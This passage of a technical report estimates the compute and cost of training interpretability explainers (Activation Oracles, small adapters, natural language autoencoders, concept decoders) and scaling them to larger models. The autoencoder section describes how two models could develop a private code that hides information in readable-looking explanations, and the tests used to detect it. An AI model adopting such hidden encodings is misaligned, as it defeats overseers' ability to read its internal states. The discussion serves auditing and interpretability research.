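Longer source texts could explain part of the gap. If they averaged 500 tokens, the subject pass would take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, three quarters of the new total, and the processor's utilisation would be 23%. Utilisation would reach 40% if the texts averaged about 1,000 tokens. The yes/no questions make up a third of the examples and mostly concern single sentences, so the web pages and chat logs would have to average over 1,500 tokens. That seems long for examples that use at most 50 neighbouring activations, though it's possible.

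Small batches are the more likely cause. With 16 examples per batch, a million examples make 62,500 steps, and each step took 0.58 seconds. One step involves about 1,000 explainer tokens and 1,600 subject tokens, which the processor could handle in 0.05 seconds at full speed. Fetching the weights from memory three times adds perhaps 0.015 seconds. Much of the remaining half second is probably the overhead of issuing many small operations, which the processor can finish faster than the program issues them. The LoRA covers seven matrices in each of 36 layers, and for each matrix it adds two small multiplications to the large one. Larger batches give the processor more work per operation, which is why Karvonen and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 64 for their 70-billion-parameter subject.

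The inefficiency hardly matters for a single run at this scale, because closing the whole gap would save under 8 GPU-hours, or $23 at the assumed $3 per hour. The inefficiency starts to matter when a group repeats the run many times, as in the search over 25 layer combinations.

### Padding and grouping by length

Padding wastes compute too. A processor handles a batch as a rectangular block, so the program pads the shorter examples with dummy tokens to match the longest. If four examples have 20, 40, 60 and 140 tokens, the block has 4 × 140 = 560 positions for 260 real tokens, so more than half the work is wasted.

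Karvonen and colleagues reduce this waste by grouping examples of similar length. They take 320 examples at a time, sort them by length and split the sorted list into 20 batches. This made training about 30% faster, with no noticeable change in the final loss or the test results. Without the grouping, the 10-hour run would have taken about 13 hours (author's arithmetic).

Sorting the entire dataset would remove nearly all the padding, but it would also separate the tasks, with the short yes/no questions together at one end of the run. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle trained on one task after another forgets the earlier ones. A group of 320 contains on average about 192 context-prediction examples, 108 yes/no questions and 20 LatentQA questions. Its short batches may be mostly yes/no questions, but batches of longer examples follow within 20 steps. Batching short questions together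 also gives one-word answers more weight than in a mixed batch, because the loss is averaged over the answer tokens in each batch.

If "length" means only the length of the explainer's input, the method can still cause heavy padding in the subject pass. A question about a ten-word sentence and one about a long web passage can be equally long, so they may share a batch. Sequence packing, which Karvonen and colleagues did not implement, avoids padding altogether by joining several examples into one long row and blocking attention between them. The program then has to track where each placeholder has moved.

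### Storing activations or recomputing them

A researcher can run the subject once and save the activations, or run it again in every training run. Stored as 16-bit numbers, an activation takes two bytes per entry, which is 8,192 bytes for a model of width 4,096, such as Qwen3-8B, and 16,384 bytes for a model of width 8,192, such as Llama-3.3-70B. A token ID takes four bytes, so an activation is about 2,000 to 4,000 times as large as the ID of its token.

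| What the program saves | Width 4,096 | Width 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million tokens, one layer | 532 GB | 1.06 TB |
| 65 million tokens, three layers | 1.6 TB | 3.2 TB |
| Only the vectors that the examples use | 104 GB | 208 GB |

All figures are the author's arithmetic. The last row is much smaller because most of the 65 million tokens are questions, answers and formatting, which have no activation attached. Many examples use only a single vector. The million examples use about 12.7 million vectors, assuming that LatentQA examples that use a whole segment average 50 positions, which Pan and colleagues give as typical.

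Karvonen and colleagues recompute the activations during training because storing them for full sequences would take too much space. If researchers choose each example's positions in advance, they need to store only the activations at those positions. These take 104 GB, which fits on an ordinary disk, but using other positions or layers later would require running the subject again.

Recomputing the subject's activations takes about 37% of a run's FLOPs in the estimate above, with the subject stopped at 75% depth. If running time follows compute, that is 3.7 of the 10 hours, or $11, which doesn't justify writing the extra code to store them for a single run. With stored activations, comparing six learning rates on the same examples would need one subject pass instead of six, saving about 18 GPU-hours, or $55 (author's arithmetic).

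Longer inputs make storing activations less attractive. An example with 50 positions from five layers uses 250 vectors, so a million such examples take up 2 TB at width 4,096. Storage is more useful with full fine-tuning, because the subject's weights can then be removed from the processor's memory before training begins.

Saving activations while the subject writes its own text is difficult. In the post *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, the interpretability company Goodfire explains that fast text-generation software merges the tokens of many requests into one long list and splits long prompts over several passes. A program that simply saves every vector therefore does not record which text and token each one came from. Running the finished text through the subject a second time avoids this problem.

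### Two sets of settings

| Setting | Latent Interpretation Tuning | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 32 | 64 |
| LoRA alpha | 64 | 128 |
| Adapted matrices | attention and MLP | all linear layers |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 128 | 16 |
| Processors for an 8B subject | four A100s | one H100 |

Pan and colleagues use a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate Karvonen and colleagues use, partly because their batch is larger. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a larger step. A common rule for this type of update scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Under that rule, Karvonen and colleagues' rate of 10⁻⁵ at 16 examples would become 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ at the 128 examples Pan and colleagues use. The rate in Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), Pan and colleagues' method, is still about 3.5 times as high. In both recipes,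 α is twice the rank r, so the factor α/r in the LoRA formula is 2.

LIT's training run is long for its small dataset, with published loss curves that extend to about 9,000 steps. If each step is one batch of 128 and each dialogue has ten questions, the run covers 1.15 million examples and uses every question about seven times. At about 90 tokens per example, the explainer's part of the computation takes 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 1.5 times as much as the Activation Oracle's (author's arithmetic). The oracle's training repeats no examples.

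Karvonen and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 10% of steps, then lower it linearly to zero. They also switch off a random 5% of the LoRA's inputs at each step, a standard way to reduce memorisation of the training data. To choose the peak rate, they tried six values from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ on Gemma-2-9B. An oracle trained on the full mixture did about equally well at every rate except the highest, where its training loss was much higher. LIT's 10⁻⁴ was among the values that worked, even with the small batch. The performance of an oracle trained on LatentQA alone varied much more across these rates, so the learning rate needs more care when the training data are narrow.

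A Gemma run took 12 H100-hours, so the six runs on the full mixture took about 72 H100-hours, or $216 at the assumed rental price. The result depended little on the learning rate, so another group using a broad mixture and a similar model could reasonably start from 10⁻⁵ and skip the search.

The results for Claude Haiku 3.5 are a reason not to rely on this too much. Its oracles were more sensitive to the learning rate, and some changes that improved yes/no answers made open-ended answers worse. Karvonen and colleagues chose one rate using validation results and some tests that they did not otherwise report, and they concede that it wasn't the best rate for classification. Haiku's training differed from that of the other models in several ways, so the cause of the sensitivity is unclear. Tuning the rate on yes/no questions alone, because they are easy to score, could produce an oracle that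 describes activations badly.

### Trying out a training task cheaply

Most new training tasks don't help, and a full run is a slow way to find out. Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their tests within the first 10% of training, so a short run can usually show whether a task is useful. They put that point at about 200,000 tokens, but 10% of their 50-million-token runs is 5 million, which is the safer figure to plan with. At the speed of the Qwen3-8B run, 5 million tokens take about 46 minutes and cost $2.30, or $7 for three random seeds (author's arithmetic).

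A short run should have its own complete learning-rate schedule. Under the schedule described above, the rate has just reached its peak after 10% of the steps, so stopping a full run there would test the task without the rest of the schedule, which every finished oracle goes through.

Researchers should measure success with a set of tests they fixed beforehand, since the loss can fall without any gain in ability. Bauer and colleagues look for improvement across many tests at once. They first hoped to build a better oracle by training on narrow tasks, each about one property of a chain of thought. An oracle trained on such a task regularly matched a linear probe's accuracy but never significantly exceeded it. They therefore treat the probe's accuracy as the level an oracle should generally reach. An oracle that has learned only one task does the same job as a probe but uses many times the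 compute.

They also warn that changes to the learning rate, the rank or alpha can destabilise training. If one of these changes along with the task, a poor result could come from either the task or unstable training, so it is best to hold all three fixed while comparing tasks.

A task that adds a little throughout training may look useless after a short run of 5 million tokens. Bauer and colleagues stopped at 50 million tokens, short of the original 65 million. They expect further training to improve the scores, but report that the ranking of their recipes was already stable. It is reasonable to drop a task that shows no gain at all in a short run, but if there is a small gain on most tests, a longer run to settle the question costs only $20 to $30.

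## Training a small adapter, or training without labels

A LoRA explainer for an 8-billion-parameter subject model has about 175 million trainable weights and needs a label for every example. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, train as few as 4,097 parameters and leave the model itself unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use natural language autoencoders to reduce the need for labels. They train two large models, but most of the training signal comes from the activations themselves.

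### A small map in front of a frozen model

An untrained Patchscope usually injects an activation unchanged or multiplied by a constant. The best constant differs from one vector to the next, and with a bad one the model still writes fluent text, so the failure is hard to notice. Pepper and colleagues train the step between reading and injecting. They scale the activation h to length 1 and compute

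$$z = \alpha h + b$$

where α is a single number and b is a vector as wide as h. The prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder, and z replaces the placeholder's embedding. Training adjusts α and b until the frozen model answers with the right label. For a model of width d, that is d + 1 trainable numbers, or 4,097 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They also tried larger maps. One adds a low-rank term, UVᵀh, where U and V are thin matrices, as in LoRA. Another replaces α with a full matrix W.

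The training data are pairs of a vector and a short description. Some of the vectors are sparse autoencoder directions, which already have descriptions. The others come from running the subject model on prompts such as "Tell me about bananas" for 49,637 Wikipedia topics and subtracting the average activation over all topics, which leaves what is particular to each one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote about 840,000 descriptions of these topics for roughly $300, or 0.04 cents each, compared with 2 or 3 cents for the labels discussed earlier (author's arithmetic). They are cheap because each is a few words long and one call covers several topics.

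| Map | Trainable numbers | Loss, new autoencoder directions | Loss, new Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| αh | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| αh + UVᵀh + b, rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

Adding b accounts for about 85% of the total improvement on the autoencoder directions. But b is the same for every activation, so it can't carry information about a particular one. It works like a learned word in the prompt that sets the kind of answer the model gives. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on labels in capital letters, the model answered in capitals as long as b dominated the sum, and stopped doing so when they scaled h up.

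The fall in loss therefore overstates how much better the model reads activations. Some wrong answers also come from the adapter itself. Given a vector of zeros, the adapter trained on Wikipedia topics described the Russian composer of *Eugene Onegin*, so a specific answer doesn't prove that the activation contained specific information.

The full matrix overfits on autoencoder directions, where its training loss fell to 0.64 but its loss on new directions stayed at 1.74. It does best on the Wikipedia vectors, probably because over 90% of their variance lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, which makes individual vectors harder to memorise.

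### How it compares with no training and with LoRA

For the Wikipedia topics, a search program uses the generated description to look for the matching topic among about 50,000. With the full matrix, the correct topic came first 82.9% of the time, compared with 0.04% for the untrained method. Trying six injection strengths per vector and counting the best result raises these figures to 93.7% and 1.3%, but a user who doesn't know the topic can't tell which result is best.

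To score a description of an autoencoder direction, the model writes short texts that fit the description, and a program checks whether the direction is active on them. On Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts activated the direction when the description came from the best adapter, 48.1% when it came from the untrained method, and 50.0% when it was the stored description used as a training label. Pepper and colleagues compare the adapter to a regression line, which can be more accurate than the noisy points it was fitted to. Part of the adapter's lead over its labels comes from choosing among six different candidates. Adding five paraphrases of each label to give the same choice raised the labels' score to 60.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter scored no higher than the paraphrased labels.

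They also trained Activation Oracles with rank-4 LoRA on the same pairs. The oracle identified 81.6% of the topics, slightly fewer than the adapter, and scored 62.3% on autoencoder directions from Llama-3.1-8B, where the adapter scored 59.2%. The two are about equal at this task, which has a single fixed question. The comparison does not cover the full recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, which uses rank 64 and a million varied examples and produces an oracle that can answer different questions.

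Adapters transfer poorly between kinds of vector. On one set of autoencoder directions, the full matrix trained on Wikipedia topics scored 22.1%, compared with 30.1% for the untrained method and 39.3% for the simple map. On Gemma, however, the simple map scored 17.1%, below the untrained method's 28.5%.

Pepper and colleagues tested ordinary activations, which mix many concepts, using prompts that require an unstated step. For example, Llama correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without naming Plato. The simple map recovered the missing name for 91% of 500 such prompts, compared with 56% without training and 86% for a set of linear probes. A prompt counted as solved if the name appeared in any of its roughly 6,400 descriptions (author's arithmetic), from any layer or position. Even among the prompts that both the trained and untrained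 methods solved, only about 4% of the map's descriptions contained the name, so someone who didn't already suspect the right name would have a hard time finding it.

### What a small adapter saves

The 4,097 numbers, with their gradients and running averages, take up 66 kilobytes of memory, compared with 2.8 GB for a rank-64 LoRA (author's arithmetic). The model's own weights still have to fit in the processor's memory.

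The saving in compute is almost nil. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the injected vector z. The gradients for the adapter are then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = g \cdot h$$

These take very little computation once g is known. But z enters at the first layer, so finding g still requires running forward and backward through every frozen layer and storing intermediate results, as with LoRA. The adapter saves only the compute that the LoRA matrices add, about 3%. Injecting at a later layer would shorten the backward pass, but Pan and colleagues got weaker results from late injection.

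Training on autoencoder directions also saves compute, because they are stored vectors and require no forward pass through the subject model. Most of the improvement comes from the first 20,000 to 30,000 vectors. A single adapter trained on all 32 layers scored slightly higher than 32 separate adapters (65.7% against 64.7%), so there is no need to search for the best layer to read.

Pepper and colleagues list training times of 4 to 6 hours on one A100 for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for models of 70 billion. If these are wall-clock hours, the larger run takes 27 to 45 GPU-hours, although their main text gives about 10. Either figure is well below the 90 GPU-hours of the 70-billion-parameter Activation Oracle, but the oracle was trained on a million examples. The adapter was trained on 61,521 vectors, probably with at most five passes through them,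 for a total of about 300,000 examples.

They concede that they have not tried varied questions or context prediction, and have not tested the adapters on auditing tasks.

### Scoring an explanation by reconstruction

A natural language autoencoder evaluates an explanation by checking whether another model can recover the activation from that explanation alone, so it needs no reference description. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes three copies of one model: a frozen subject that supplies the activations, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation.

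The verbalizer is a complete copy of the subject and writes up to about 500 tokens per activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the read layer. It reads the explanation, and a trained affine map converts its last activation into the reconstruction. In the released version for Llama-3.3-70B, read at layer 53, the verbalizer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor 47 billion, according to Hugging Face's *NLA Models*. Training all of these weights at 16 bytes each would take 1.9 TB, the memory of 24 H100s, not counting intermediate results (author's arithmetic).

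For an activation h and an explanation z, which is now a text, training minimises the average squared distance

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

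### A first stage that does use labels

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training because an unmodified copy of the subject writes only nonsense about an injected activation. They cut off texts at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of each text that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This stage usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

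These lists are labels, so the method becomes unsupervised only at the next stage. Opus receives the text but not the activation, with a prompt to imagine what another model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases. The lists' style of short paragraphs with bold headings persists to the end of training.

### The reinforcement learning step

The reconstructor can go on learning by ordinary regression, since both its input and its target are known. The verbalizer can't, because the program picks each word of an explanation by a random draw and no gradient passes through the draw. Reinforcement learning gets around this by making whole explanations more or less likely according to a reward. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO. One step works as follows:

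1. The subject produces a batch of activations.
2. The verbalizer writes a group of different explanations for each one.
3. The reconstructor turns every explanation into a vector, and the program computes its reward r, which is higher the smaller the error.
4. The program compares each explanation with the rest of its group and raises the probability of the better ones.
5. The reconstructor takes one regression step on the same explanations.

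In the standard form of GRPO, the comparison in step 4 is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose that three explanations of one activation have rewards of −0.30, −0.25 and −0.20. The program makes the third more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the second roughly as it was.

The versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. An independent version, described in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, went from an FVE of 53% to about 78% in 800 steps, with eight explanations per activation. These figures aren't safe to compare, because a different choice of baseline alone raises the FVE by about 10 percentage points, according to Hugging Face's *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the notes to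 another reproduction.

A higher FVE also doesn't necessarily mean more useful explanations. Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three Claude models but the best scores on four of five tests of what the explanations contained. On one of these, a classification test, reinforcement learning raised its score only from 83% to 86%.

### Keeping the text readable

An explanation can give a low reconstruction error without making sense. The two models could learn a private code in which "purple seven seven" stands for a certain direction, and the FVE would be excellent. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

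Starting from readable summaries is the main safeguard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the verbalizer as it was before reinforcement learning. A code would need words to which the reference model assigns very low probability, so the penalty would be large.

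To check for a code, they paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. These changes would have broken a code that depended on particular words or their order. The text could still carry some hidden information, and they expect enough further training to produce a code. Writing quality already declines steadily during training.

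*Some observations about NLA explanations*, an outside analysis of the Gemma 3 12B version, reports that replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen explanation consistently gave worse reconstructions than deleting it. This could happen because the reconstructor responds to the paragraphs' meaning or because it reads them as a code, so the paraphrasing test is better evidence of which it does.

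Copying the input would also give good reconstructions without explaining anything. The length limit prevents complete copying because the training texts are longer than 500 tokens, but explanations sometimes quote the text word for word.

### Forty passes for one activation

The table shows the computation needed for one activation with eight explanations of 500 tokens each. N is the number of parameters in the subject model, and the reconstructor has two thirds as many. The estimate assumes that all the weights in both models are trained, and it leaves out the prompts.

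| Work | Passes | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the explanations | 4,000, one per token | 8,000 N |
| Reconstructing the activation | 8 forward | 5,300 N |
| Updating the reconstructor | 8 backward | 10,700 N |
| Running the reference model for the penalty | 8 forward | 8,000 N |
| Updating the verbalizer | 8 forward, 8 backward | 24,000 N |
| Total | 4,000 short and 40 long | 56,000 N |

A supervised example in the run on Qwen3-8B takes one subject pass, one forward pass and one backward pass, for a total of about 410 N. An autoencoder therefore takes roughly 140 times as much compute per activation, or about 100 times if it also uses LoRA. Even a separate 500-token subject pass for every activation would add only about 1% to the autoencoder's compute (author's arithmetic throughout).

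The Gemma run took a day and a half on 16 H100s, which is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per hour. An Activation Oracle for a model of that size would take about 34 GPU-hours if training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the autoencoder's reinforcement learning alone costs about 17 times as much. The run had time for about 270,000 activations, assuming the processors ran at 20% of their peak speed (author's arithmetic). The gap would be much wider if the run used as many activations as the oracle has examples. Each further gain in FVE also takes more steps than the last, because FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

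Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating up to 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and they also rule out using the autoencoder on every token while a model is being trained.

The money pays for an explanation that doesn't depend on a question. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. An auditor using an Activation Oracle would have had to think to ask about the user's native language, and the question itself might have prompted the answer. The explanations still contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and check the findings by other means.

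Training an autoencoder is not worth the compute for someone who only wants a better question-answering explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers for Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA data and compared them with models that had first learned to predict the preceding text. Both kinds beat a model without this preparation. The text-predicting models were often about as good as the verbalizers and took less compute, and additional reinforcement learning did not reliably help. Bauer and colleagues expect autoencoders to replace context prediction as a first stage, and these results are evidence against that. The evidence is tentative because rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. On one test, the models with the most context-prediction training repeated the preceding text instead of answering the question.

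### Predictive Concept Decoders

Neither an oracle nor an autoencoder shows which part of an activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, restrict what the explainer receives so that a user can inspect it. An encoder compares the activation a with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that respond most strongly:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

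TopK sets all but the largest responses to zero, and the second matrix turns the remaining ones back into a vector of the original width. A decoder, a copy of the subject model with a LoRA adapter, receives this vector in place of the activation. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

The two parts train together on web text, cut into stretches of 16 tokens. The subject reads two stretches, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third from the result. This stage needs no labels. The decoder then learns to answer questions about roughly 78 user attributes, such as marital status, while the encoder stays fixed.

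Many concepts become inactive during training. To counter this, Huang and colleagues added a term to the loss that moves inactive concepts towards current activations. Without this term, nearly a third of concepts became inactive in a run of 72 million tokens. By the rule of thumb, that run takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for Llama-3.1-8B, a little under twice as much as the Activation Oracle run on Qwen3-8B. The encoder's 268 million weights add about 2% (author's arithmetic).

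On questions about attributes left out of training, the decoder matched a LatentQA model that received the whole activation. But the bottleneck loses information on harder tasks. For one complicated attack prompt, removing the bottleneck more than tripled how often the decoder identified what the subject model was about to do.

The concepts also give limited support to the decoder's answers. When asked whether the subject was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But that description lists full stops first, and also includes formal contexts and future events. A concept that broad might respond to almost any prompt. Ruling this out would require counting how often it is also among the strongest concepts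 on harmless prompts.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts stop becoming more interpretable at around 100 million tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with 50 active directions overtakes them before that point. The researchers suggest this autoencoder may still be the best tool for studying the activations themselves.

### Matching the method to the budget

The costs below are for a subject model of about 8 billion parameters, at $3 per GPU-hour. The author extrapolated the last two rows from the FLOP estimate above and from the Gemma run.

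| Method | GPU-hours | Cost of training | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 4–6 | $12–18 | Naming the concept behind a vector |
| Activation Oracle | 10 | $30 | Answering specific questions |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | about 18 | $50 | Answers with concepts to check them against |
| Natural language autoencoder | about 170, without the first stage | $510 | Finding problems nobody thought to ask about |

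An adapter makes the most sense for a group that already has thousands of labelled directions, or that doesn't have enough memory for LoRA's optimiser state alongside a large model. Buying the Wikipedia descriptions to use as labels would cost $300, far more than the training, but they are public and work with any subject model.

For most other projects, an Activation Oracle is the better starting point, since it costs only slightly more than an adapter and can answer different questions. An autoencoder is worth the cost mainly when many people will audit the same model over months. Even then, running it on a few dozen well-chosen positions is cheaper than running it on whole transcripts.

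## Moving to a larger subject model

A researcher who has built an explainer for an 8-billion-parameter subject can reuse the code and much of the training text to build one for a 70-billion-parameter subject. However, each forward and backward pass takes 8.75 times as much compute, and the 16-bit weights no longer fit on a single H100.

### What grows, and how fast

A standard transformer with L layers of width d has roughly

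$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2$$

parameters, because the sides of each layer's matrices are proportional to d. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of width 4,096, and Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of width 8,192. The larger model is therefore only twice as wide and 2.5 times as deep, although it has almost nine times as many parameters. Some costs follow the parameters and others only the width.

| Cost | Grows with | From 8B to 70B |
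|---|---|---|
| Text and questions from an outside model | neither | unchanged |
| Subject passes and on-policy text | parameters | 8.75 times |
| Explainer of the same size as the subject | parameters | 8.75 times |
| Memory for 16-bit weights | parameters | 16 GB to 140 GB |
| LoRA weights at a fixed rank | layers × width | about 5 times |
| Stored activations from one layer | width | 2 times |
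| Stored activations from every layer | layers × width | 5 times |

All growth factors were calculated for this report. LoRA adds weights more slowly than the model grows because the number of weights in each pair of thin matrices depends on the sum of the large matrix's dimensions, not their product. At rank 64, LoRA has about 830 million weights on Llama-3.3-70B, or 1.2% of the model, compared with 2% on Qwen3-8B.

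Memory is the first obstacle. An H200 has 141 GB, so the 140 GB of weights would leave no room for training. Karvonen and colleagues stored the weights in 8 bits and put a copy on each of four H200s. Each GPU processed its own part of the batch, and the four combined their gradients. On each GPU, the weights took up 70 GB, the LoRA with its optimiser state about 13 GB, and the intermediate results about 20 GB, assuming that the batch of 64 was split evenly (author's arithmetic). At 16 bits, the total would have been 173 GB. Splitting one copy of the weights across the GPUs would also have worked, but the GPUs would have had to exchange data in every layer.

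Storing weights in 8 bits rounds them, which slightly changes the subject's activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained and tested the oracle in 8 bits, so it received the same kind of activation both times. Anyone who applies such an oracle to the 16-bit subject should ask it a few questions at both precisions to check that the answers agree.

Full fine-tuning is much harder at this size. Training all 70 billion weights takes 1.1 TB of memory, at 16 bytes per weight, and the frozen subject model needs another 140 GB. Together they need about the memory of 16 H100s, not counting intermediate results (author's arithmetic).

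### Mixture-of-experts subjects

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The remaining experts do no work on that token. Compute therefore depends on the active parameters, but the processors have to hold all of them. In the notation used earlier for a single training example, with 16-bit weights, compute C and memory M are

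$$C = 2N_{\text{active}}\,\frac{k}{L}\,T_s + 4N_{\text{active}}\,T_e, \qquad M = 2N_{\text{total}}\ \text{bytes}$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Meng and colleagues used as a judge, has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Training an explainer for it takes about three eighths as much compute per token as for Qwen3-8B, but its weights need nearly four times as much memory. A model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, would take four times the compute of the 8-billion-parameter run, or about 40 GPU-hours if the processors work equally efficiently. But its weights take up 2 TB, so loading it requires 15 H200s (author's arithmetic), which a group that could afford the training might not have.

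Small batches make the saving in compute hard to achieve. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128 experts per token, so a batch of 1,000 tokens gives each expert only about 60 tokens on average. The program must still read almost all the weights from memory and issue many small operations, the same kind of overhead that probably slowed the run on Qwen3-8B.

Researchers must also choose whether to apply LoRA to the experts or only to the attention blocks. Giving every expert its own pair of low-rank matrices steeply increases the number of trained weights, and each pair learns from only a sixteenth of the tokens. Adapting only the attention blocks avoids this but leaves most of the model unchanged. Activations can be read and injected as before, because the residual stream still has one vector per token after each layer.

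### Three measured runs

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best figures on how cost varies with model size. They trained oracles on the same mixture for three open models, all of them dense, meaning that they use all their parameters on every token.

| Subject | GPU-hours | Per billion parameters | Hardware | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 1.25 | one H100 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12 | 1.33 | one H100 | 16 |
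| Llama-3.3-70B | 90 | 1.29 | four H200s, 8-bit weights | 64 |

If GPU-hours grow as a power of the number of parameters, the smallest and largest runs give an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln(90/10)}{\ln(70/8)} \approx 1.01$$

which is almost exactly proportional (author's arithmetic). Gemma adds little to this because it is so close to Qwen in size.

The close fit may be a coincidence, because the runs differ in batch size, processor and the use of 8-bit weights as well as in model size. The processor probably matters least, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and mainly offers more and faster memory.

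Each step with the 70-billion-parameter model took 5.2 seconds (author's arithmetic, with 16 examples on each processor), more than three times the 1.6 seconds predicted from the Qwen run. The prediction assumes that a larger model uses the processor more efficiently, because each operation involves more arithmetic for the same overhead. In the Qwen run, each step took 0.58 seconds, of which only about 0.05 were arithmetic at full speed. The larger model has 80 layers to Qwen's 36, so the overhead should roughly double to 1.1 seconds, while the arithmetic grows to about 0.5. At that predicted speed, the run would take 28 GPU-hours.

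The 8-bit weights are a likely cause of the difference, because the program has to convert numbers between formats in each matrix multiplication. If so, the time lost to conversion happened to cancel the efficiency gained from larger matrices. A run at 16 bits with the weights split over several processors might have taken well under 90 GPU-hours. For planning, it is still sensible to assume proportional growth, but the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

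Meng and colleagues also report that their explainers for sparse autoencoder directions took about one hour to train on one A100 for both the 1-billion and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma models. The longest runs for the 27-billion-parameter model took about two hours on four A100s, or 8 GPU-hours. GPU time grew slightly faster than model size from 4 to 27 billion parameters but did not grow from 1 to 4 billion, presumably because overhead took up most of the time in the smaller runs. These times are rounded, but they suggest that testing on a very small model saves less time than its size implies.

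### Oracles for 27-billion-parameter models

By 2026, researchers were using oracles for medium-sized models too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) compares four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes in more detail how an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was trained. The training run used a rank-16 LoRA and 4,500 steps of 64 examples, totaling 288,000 examples and 22.6 million explainer tokens.

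That is about a third of the tokens in the original recipe. By the rule of thumb, training the explainer took 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly more than the 2.1 × 10¹⁸ of the Qwen3-8B run, although the model is more than three times as large. At the same speed per parameter and token, the run would take about 12 GPU-hours, or $35 at $3 per hour (author's arithmetic). The number of training tokens doesn't have to grow with the subject model, and most of the improvement comes early in training, so using fewer tokens is a reasonable way to limit the cost of moving to a larger subject model.

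The recipe also uses activations from every layer of the subject without lengthening the explainer's prompt. It injects each layer's activation into the same layer of the explainer, so each position needs only one placeholder. Bauer and colleagues needed five placeholders per position for five layers. Injecting layer by layer requires an explainer with the same number of layers as the subject, and the subject's forward pass can no longer stop early.

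### What a larger model gains

Pan and colleagues trained explainers for Llama-3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same dialogues. Test loss fell as model size increased. Model size apparently made more difference than quadrupling the number of dialogues, since they plot the loss curves on a scale from about 0.9 to 1.3, compared with 1.00 to 1.10 in their dataset-size experiment. They also tested how well the three smaller explainers identified hidden personas.

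| Size of subject and explainer | Varied personas | Scientists only |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 30% | 12% |
| 3B | 96% | 88% |
| 8B | 100% | 92% |

Almost all of the improvement comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Each list has 25 personas, so each four-point difference between 3 and 8 billion is a single persona. Scores are also close to the maximum at 8 billion, so the test could not show any advantage the 70-billion-parameter explainer might have.

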